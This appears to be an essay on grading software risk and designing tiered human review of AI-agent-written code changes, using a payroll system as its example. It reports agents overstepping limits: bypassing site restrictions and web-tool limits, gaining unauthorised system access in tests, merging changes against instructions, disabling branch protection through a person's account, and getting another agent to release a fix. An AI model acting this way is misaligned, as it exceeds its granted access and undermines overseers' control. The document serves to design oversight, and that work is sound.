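Software levels and safety classes are based on the harm a finished product could cause in use. Writing a bad line of flight control code can't by itself crash an airliner, because many checks stand between the developer's computer and the aircraft. An AI agent may have far more direct access to the outside world. If it can run commands, send web requests and use real accounts, it can cause harm before it submits any code.

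Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples from October. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

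Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

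Those security tests involved attacking computer systems and ran without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the figure of 9 in 43 doesn't indicate how often an agent would misbehave while editing a payroll program. But the incidents do show that grading the finished software isn't enough, because none of the harm came from releasing a program.

A team can repair the assumption with access control, which companies already use to limit what human contractors can touch. It can grade the agent's access separately from the code. Changing the margins on a payslip is a low-grade change, but an agent that makes it while logged in to an account that can edit the live pay records could do as much damage as a bad payout program. The team could instead give the agent a copy of the database with invented employees, and no way to contact the bank.

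Limits on access can contain mistakes, as the accidental internet connection shows, so a second barrier is useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Searching the records afterwards is much less reliable. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained an incident from January, which the company did not find until August or later. A payroll team might not have that long to discover that an agent had changed someone's bank details.

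### Approval by an outside authority

In most industries, the developer and the customer agree on whether software is acceptable. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that civil aviation adds an independent certification authority, which makes the final decision about the aircraft. The FAA approves software only for specific products. Holloway and Graydon think this may be wise, because judging whether the evidence is adequate requires the details of an actual project.

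A team with coding agents usually has no such authority, and it would be hard to create one that worked as fast as the agents. If agents submit 200 changes a day for 250 working days, the team must decide on 50,000 changes a year. An outside assessor who spent half an hour on each would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

Regulators rely partly on an aircraft software developer's processes and its record of following them, rather than reading every line of code. For example, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies keep using established DO-178B processes for new projects under certain conditions. One is that the processes have no known deficiencies, such as those found in audits or reviews.

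An ordinary company could similarly have someone outside the software team regularly examine a sample of past changes, including how the team graded them. That person could have the power to stop further releases until the team fixed any problems. DO-178C requires quality assurance staff to have similar power, and a refusal by an engineer acting for the FAA led Lockheed to replace the worst C-130J program.

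Frequent releases also keep each change small, so it is easier to understand than a year's work, and the team may learn within hours that it has broken something. This is a good reason to require less approval in advance for changes whose mistakes people can notice and undo. Finding a mistake quickly doesn't help if it has already sent a payment that the company can't recover.

For most changes, then, periodic outside audits are a reasonable substitute for outside approval. But someone outside the team should still approve each release that could do irreversible harm, even if this delays it.

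### The cost of checking and how AI affects it

The levels exist largely because it would be far too expensive for aircraft makers to do the Level A work on everything, including the seat-back entertainment software. If thorough checking cost nothing, there would be little reason to have lower levels.

An industry estimate from the time of DO-178B gives how many lines of code an engineer can complete per day at each level, including all the required work. The last column applies this estimate to a 10,000-line program.

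| Level | Lines per engineer per day | Engineer-days for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 830 to 3,300 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 500 to 1,250 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 250 to 670 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 160 to 400 |

A line at Level A therefore takes roughly five to eight times as much work as a line at Level D. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) cites the same range for Level A and puts the cost at about $100 a line. It also reports that certifying a complex Level A system costs at least $25 million and typically takes five years or more. Most of the effort goes into checking. According to Aviation Week's *WHILE IT MIGHT TAKE ONLY ONE MAN-YEAR*, code that takes one person-year to write could take another six to ten to certify at Level A, depending on the engineers' experience with the process.

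These are estimates, and people in the industry disagree about which step up in level adds the most cost. AFuzion, for example, calls it a myth that the largest increase comes between Levels B and A. The ranges in the table overlap too much to show which increase is largest.

Mathematical proof was already reducing some of these costs before coding agents existed. Airbus used it in place of unit tests for some software on the A380, A400M and A350. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30% to 50%, though Airbus has not published its own figures. Dassault Aviation reported saving about one person-month per release of its flight software. Heimdahl and colleagues explain that proof is especially useful for maintenance because engineers can rerun the verification after a change instead of modifying and repeating costly tests.

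But people still had to write many of the more difficult proofs by hand, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) blames this cost for the rarity of fully verified software. Agents can now do much of that work:

- In *The Prover Is the Judge*, agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK along with proofs that it was free of certain errors. The cost of this assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.
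- *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many agents working in parallel to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Their work came to 1.6 million lines, mostly proofs, and an ordinary program checks all of them.
- In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, agents built proved checkers for solvers, the programs that search for answers to logical problems and on which many proof tools depend. One of the checkers was as fast as the fastest unproved equivalent.

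Simpler errors can be cheaper to repair automatically. Dantas and colleagues report that their proof tool, combined with a language model, fixed without human intervention up to 80% of two common kinds of memory error in a collection of 50,000 C programs. They estimate that fixing a simple fault costs well under $1 in computing, but they developed the tool and have not published an exact figure.

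If the 20-fold to 40-fold saving applied to all the work at Level A, which nobody has shown, a $100 line would cost $2.50 to $5, and a program of 10,000 lines would cost $25,000 to $50,000 instead of $1 million. Level A would then be worth its cost for much more software, but not all of it. It would be a good investment for the payroll system's tax calculation, where a small mistake could take $2.4 million from employees in a year, but not for the payslip layout, where the worst ordinary mistake might cost $20,000.

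The saving is also much greater for producing proofs than for deciding what to prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a data-encoding program was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support, and another program derived encryption keys with two parts swapped. Both passed their proofs. The project relied on other methods to catch such defects, including tests with known answers, trials with other systems and human review of the specifications, the precise statements that the proofs are about.

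A payroll team would face the same problem if someone entered last year's tax bands. An agent could still prove that the program applies those bands correctly, but employees would pay the wrong amount of tax.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which reports on one person who directed a group of agents to prove a theorem and design a chip, similarly found that AI had made candidate proofs much easier to produce but had not by itself made them easier to trust. It also argues that machine checking has become essential to productivity, because people can't otherwise use work that arrives so quickly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that people should now concentrate on the specifications.

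This weakens the case for letting low-grade software skip automated checks. IEC 62304 requires no unit verification for Class A, for example, which made sense when a person had to write every test. If an agent can write useful tests for a few cents and a computer can run them in seconds, a team may as well test every change.

Automated checks can still take a lot of people's time. An engineer would need about 410 hours to go through the 2,462 findings in Stroud's example at ten minutes each. An agent could sort the findings much faster, but someone would then have to decide how far to trust its dismissals.

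The assumption that checking takes too much effort to apply everywhere is therefore failing for work that a computer can do and verify by itself. It still holds for checks that need people who understand what the software is for. A team should use grades mainly to decide what those people review, and should run the automated checks on everything.

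## Writing and testing a tiered review rule for agent-written changes

A review rule sets which pull requests people read, how carefully they read them, and who reads them. Few organisations seem to have a firm one. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently, and 47% relied on agents to review the code those agents had written.

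### Rules that companies already use

Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps its website, documentation and dashboards in one repository that gets over 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model grades each one by risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a person's approval. Changes to styling, tests, documentation or features that are still switched off are low risk, and an AI agent can approve them. A change to 100 or more files always needs a person's approval.

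Meta's system, RADAR, has more layers, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. An agent often works from standing instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Its changes can merge without human review only if earlier changes made under the same instructions caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. Each change must then pass fixed rules, a risk-score check, and a review by a language model. Meta excludes some code from the system, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting, so much of a payroll system would probably be excluded.

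*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes the review system used at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. More than a dozen AI reviewers each look for a different kind of problem, and an ordinary program uses their findings to grade the change's risk as low, medium or high. A person must always review changes to logins, permissions, secrets or encryption, and to who may approve future changes. AI may approve an agent's low-risk change, but a person has to merge it.

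*AI is approving our pull requests* describes a similar system at Intercom, which makes customer service software. Its AI reviewer refuses large changes and asks the author to break them up.

| Company | Share approved without a human reviewer | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% | No reverts among 671 changes |
| Meta | About 60% of eligible changes | A third as many reverts per change as elsewhere, and a fiftieth as many incidents |
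| Rewind | About 40% | No reverts or incidents in the first two weeks, one of them a trial |
| Intercom | 19% | No reverts in a pilot of over 100 changes |

### How much the outcomes prove

These companies chose the changes they thought safest, so those changes should fail less often than the rest even if the AI review caught nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

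Vercel's comparison is fairer because Vercel also tracked 513 low-risk changes that people still reviewed. Engineers reverted two of them, or 0.4%, so human review made no visible difference. But authors could choose whether to ask for a review, and engineers revert only the mistakes they notice. A change that took $5 too much tax from everyone might go unnoticed for most of a year and count as a success until then.

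The samples are also small for such rare events. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. At Meta, about two changes in a thousand cause an outage. At that rate, 500 ordinary changes would have a 37% chance of causing no outages (0.998⁵⁰⁰).

Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage. That shows human approval is no guarantee, but if people had to approve every change, they must also have approved the ones that went wrong. In a more telling case at Vercel, the company's model graded a change to the site's redirects as high risk, a person reviewed and approved it, and it still caused an incident.

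Not every company reports such good results. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* says that merges on its busiest days roughly doubled as AI came to write most of its new code, and that incidents grew about in proportion to the number of changes. Each change may have been as safe as before, but customers are affected by the total number of incidents.

### Predicting which changes will cause failures

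Some companies also estimate how likely each change is to go wrong. Meta trained a language model on its own past changes to produce a Diff Risk Score, the probability that a change will cause a production incident. It first used the score to avoid stopping all releases during sensitive periods. During one such event in 2024, its engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that would otherwise have waited (Meta, 2025).

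*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the riskiest 10% of changes by this score include over 40% of those that cause outages. Suppose engineers submit 10,000 changes, 20 of which would cause an outage. Flagging the riskiest 1,000 would cover about eight of the 20 and leave about 12 among the other 9,000. A flagged change would be about six times as likely to cause an outage as an unflagged one, but most outages would still come from unflagged changes, and more than 99% of flagged changes would not cause an outage.

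A predictor at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, did better on past data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that 92.6% of the changes the predictor flagged were risky, and that it caught 78.8% of the risky changes, missing about one in five. The paper left a trial during live events for future work.

The best evidence for using such scores comes from a randomised trial at Meta. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers over 15,000 changes with scores in the riskiest 5%. For some of these changes, the system added a reviewer who knew the code and warned authors who tried to merge without that person's approval. Reviewers commented more, authors revised more, and the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The trial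 shows that a team can direct more attention to risky changes with little extra review time, though a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer outages.

A score like Meta's is a poor reason to reduce review of critical code because it estimates how likely an outage is, not how much harm a mistake could do. A payroll program can miscalculate everyone's tax without causing an outage. A team can use a high score to raise a change's tier but shouldn't use a low score to lower it.

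### A three-tier rule

The rule below uses the payroll components' grades to assign each change a review tier, which sets how much review it gets. A change takes the grade of the most critical component it can reach.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What puts a change here** | It can reach only low components | It can reach a medium component but no high one | It can reach a high component, or something that nobody has graded |
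| **Evidence required** | All automated checks pass, and a search shows what the change can reach | Also, tests with expected results that a person took from the original request, and a tested way to undo the effects | Also, a trial run on last month's data with every difference explained, and a list of decisions the request left open |
| **Who must check it** | A different AI model, then a person briefly | A person who did not direct the agent | A person who did not direct the agent and who works out what the code should do before reading it; also someone outside the team if the harm could be irreversible |
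| **What forbids a lower tier** | There is no lower tier | Someone makes decisions from the output, or people could not correct a mistake within days | It can move money, change tax, expose private data, alter permissions or weaken the review rule |

A change to the payslip's margins would be low, a change to the monthly totals page medium, and a change to the tax calculation high.

**Any change without a grade goes to the high tier, and the agent that wrote a change does not set its tier.**

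Sending ungraded changes to the high tier makes grading mistakes visible. If someone adds a component and forgets to grade it, its first harmless change will get a 90-minute review, and somebody will complain. If ungraded changes went to the low tier, nobody would notice. Vercel's default is closer to the low-tier rule, because its model grades a change low when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Vercel tuned the model to err towards high grades, but it still graded about 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as low risk.

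The second rule removes a conflict of interest. The software company Ona does not let engineers grade their own changes, because they would be tempted to game the system (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). An agent that has learned to finish tasks quickly may similarly favour a lower tier. It can supply facts, such as which functions it changed, but an ordinary program should look up the tier in a file that only people can edit. The agent, or any AI reviewer, may still ask for a higher tier.

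Permissions have to enforce this, because agents may not follow instructions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 12 weeks of agent-written changes at Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up where Manji leads engineering. One agent was told to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Other agents used Manji's account to switch off the protection on the main code, merge changes and switch the protection back on. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate incidents but not change code. It asked a second agent to release a fix, and human review stopped it. A team therefore has to consider what an agent can get other agents to do as well as what it can do itself.

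A change's tier does not depend on its size. North's example is a 12-line database change that could lock a table of 50 million rows and take a service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may be harmless. Larger changes are still harder to review well, so a team can reasonably refuse very large ones.

Configuration changes need the same care as code changes. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* lets them merge after an AI review without a second person, but Meta lists configuration changes as a large source of production incidents. In the payroll system, one setting might determine which year's tax table the program uses, so changing a single digit of it would belong in the high tier.

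The rule also needs an emergency procedure, or people will make up their own. At Bashi AI, 18 merges went ahead without the required evidence in the week the team started working under its rule, mostly under a recorded emergency. Fourteen were approved afterwards, and four never were. The payroll team could let two named people release an urgent fix together, then block the next release until someone completes the missing review.

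### A month on the payroll system

Suppose agents submit 600 changes to the payroll system in a month, and the rule puts 360 in the low tier, 180 in the medium tier and 60 in the high tier.

| Tier | Changes | Minutes of human review each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 360 | 5 | 30 |
| Medium | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| High | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| **Total** | **600** | | **180** |

Giving every change the same 20 minutes would take 200 hours. The tiers save only 20 hours, or 10%, but they give half of all the review time to the 60 most dangerous changes, so each of those gets 90 minutes instead of 20.

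The saving depends on correct grades. Suppose 18 of the 360 low-tier changes belong in the high tier. Reviewing them properly would take another 85 minutes each, or 25.5 hours, and bring the month's total to 205.5 hours. In that case, the team's apparent saving came from skipping work that its own rule required.

### Finding changes in the wrong tier

Before the rule takes effect, the team can test it without letting it decide anything. Vercel's model graded changes silently for about three weeks while engineers checked its grades and adjusted its instructions. Vercel then showed the grades to everyone before letting any change skip review. It decided in advance what would end the experiment, such as a revert rate more than three times the normal rate of 1.7%. That limit would be too loose for payroll, where the team might stop after one wrong payment from a low-tier change.

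Once the rule is in use, a reviewer should regularly regrade a random sample of low-tier changes without seeing their original tiers. The sample should also include a few medium- and high-tier changes, because a reviewer who expects every change to be low-tier will probably grade it that way.

A small audit can miss a serious problem. If the auditor picks 36 of the 360 low-tier changes, each of the 18 misgraded ones has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. The actual chance is slightly lower, about 14%, because the auditor never picks the same change twice. The table also shows the chance if only three changes are in the wrong tier.

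| Low-tier changes audited | Chance of missing all 18 | Chance of missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14% | 73% |
| 54 | 5% | 61% |
| 72 | 2% | 51% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 42% |

An audit is therefore likely to find a common grading mistake but can easily miss a rare one. Even with 27 changes in the wrong tier, an audit of 36 changes would find none of them about one time in 20, so a clean result doesn't prove that every change was graded correctly.

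At 20 minutes a change, auditing 36 changes takes 12 hours and brings the month's total to 192 hours. Auditing 72 would bring it to 204, slightly more than reviewing every change equally would take. The team could instead audit 36 every month. If 5% of low-tier changes are still in the wrong tier each month, the chance that two consecutive audits find none of them is about 2%.

It could also drop the five-minute reviews, which take 30 hours a month and may catch little, and use that time for 20-minute audits of 90 randomly chosen changes. The other 270 changes would merge without anyone looking at them, so this makes sense only if low-tier code can't do much damage.

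Choosing part of the sample deliberately can also help. At Anthropic, people review a sample of automated approvals weighted towards riskier changes. The payroll auditor might take half the sample from changes to shared code and choose the other half at random, in case the problem is somewhere nobody suspects.

When an audit finds a misgraded change, the team should look for the cause. If, for example, the search for connections missed a program that reads the pay table directly, every earlier change to that table may have received too low a tier. The team should regrade those changes and do the additional review for any that move to a higher tier.

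Teams can also test the rule against incidents. Rewind's system links each incident report to the change behind it and shows whether AI approved that change. If a low-tier payroll change causes a $200,000 loss, its grade was wrong, and the team should raise the grade of whatever component made the loss possible. If the change was already high-tier, the grade was right but the review failed, and the team should ask which evidence would have exposed the mistake.

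A long period without incidents does not justify lowering a grade, because the payout job could still pay everyone twice. A record like Meta's 60 days helps only in deciding whether to trust a source of routine changes.

### How such rules fail

The first sign of drift towards the lowest tier is a growing share of low-tier changes when the work hasn't changed. Moving 90 changes a month from medium to low would save the payroll team 22.5 hours, so nobody has much reason to object. Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold to let the safest 50% of changes qualify, up from 25%. Adams and colleagues found no sign of harm, but they give incident rates for the whole period rather than before and after the change. A target for AI approvals would add to the pressure to put changes in the lowest tier. Intercom mentions a goal of more than 50% and argues that its purpose is to remove a bottleneck. North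 expects Rewind's share to fall as the system covers more varied work, and cares more about how many approvals are wrong.

Authors may also split a change so that each part seems to have little effect. Suppose an agent adds a way of rounding tax but nothing uses it yet, so the change gets the low tier. A week later, a second change edits one setting to turn it on. The second change belongs in the high tier, but its reviewer may read only the edited setting. Vercel's low grade for switched-off features has the same weakness unless turning a feature on triggers a review of all of its code. A run of low-tier changes from one task, or to the same files, followed by a small change that connects them is a sign of splitting, and the team should grade those changes together.

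Splitting is often good practice, though. After Ona started letting AI approve changes of fewer than 1,000 lines that met five other conditions, engineers wrote smaller changes and merges rose from 1,316 to 4,149 in four weeks. Some of that increase may be the same work split into more pieces. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven related pull requests into a working copy in 58 seconds, before the automated tests had started on six of them. The strictest check belongs at the merge into the main code, where the combined change needed a new approval and a passing test.

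Approval without reading is harder to see, because it leaves the same record as a careful review. Before Vercel changed its process, more than half of human approvals came without a comment, and 18% came within five minutes. Google Cloud describes developers on one of its teams who began to click "Approve" by reflex because they faced a constant stream of small requests. At Bashi AI, 71 of 263 merges in two weeks had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji may have made some of those decisions, but nobody can tell which.

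The clearest signs of careless review are approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the change, and long runs of approvals without comments. A correct change may need no comment, so the payroll team should also test its reviewers. Anthropic's security staff try to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, and the payroll team could occasionally plant a known mistake in a change that cannot be released. The team should also give agents their own accounts, and count only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

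Reviewers can leave better evidence of a review than a click on an approve button. The two engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One found a test that failed in three of five runs although the automated check had passed. For a high-tier payroll change, the reviewer could work out the tax on one payslip from the published tables and record the result. If a reviewer approves a change on a condition, the system has to block the merge until the condition is met. The engineer who found the failing test approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure first, but the system treated these as ordinary approvals and both changes merged without the fix.

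Tiers become wrong if nobody revises them as the system changes. If managers start using the monthly totals page to approve $2 million in bonuses as well as overtime, the page should move from medium to high, even if its code hasn't changed. Signs of outdated tiers are a grading file unedited for a year, incidents that led to no new grades, and exceptions whose reasons nobody remembers. Rewind reviews its system every quarter, and when engineers tell the AI reviewers to ignore a kind of problem, that exception expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. At Ona, a named executive must approve policy changes, which include switching to a different AI model.
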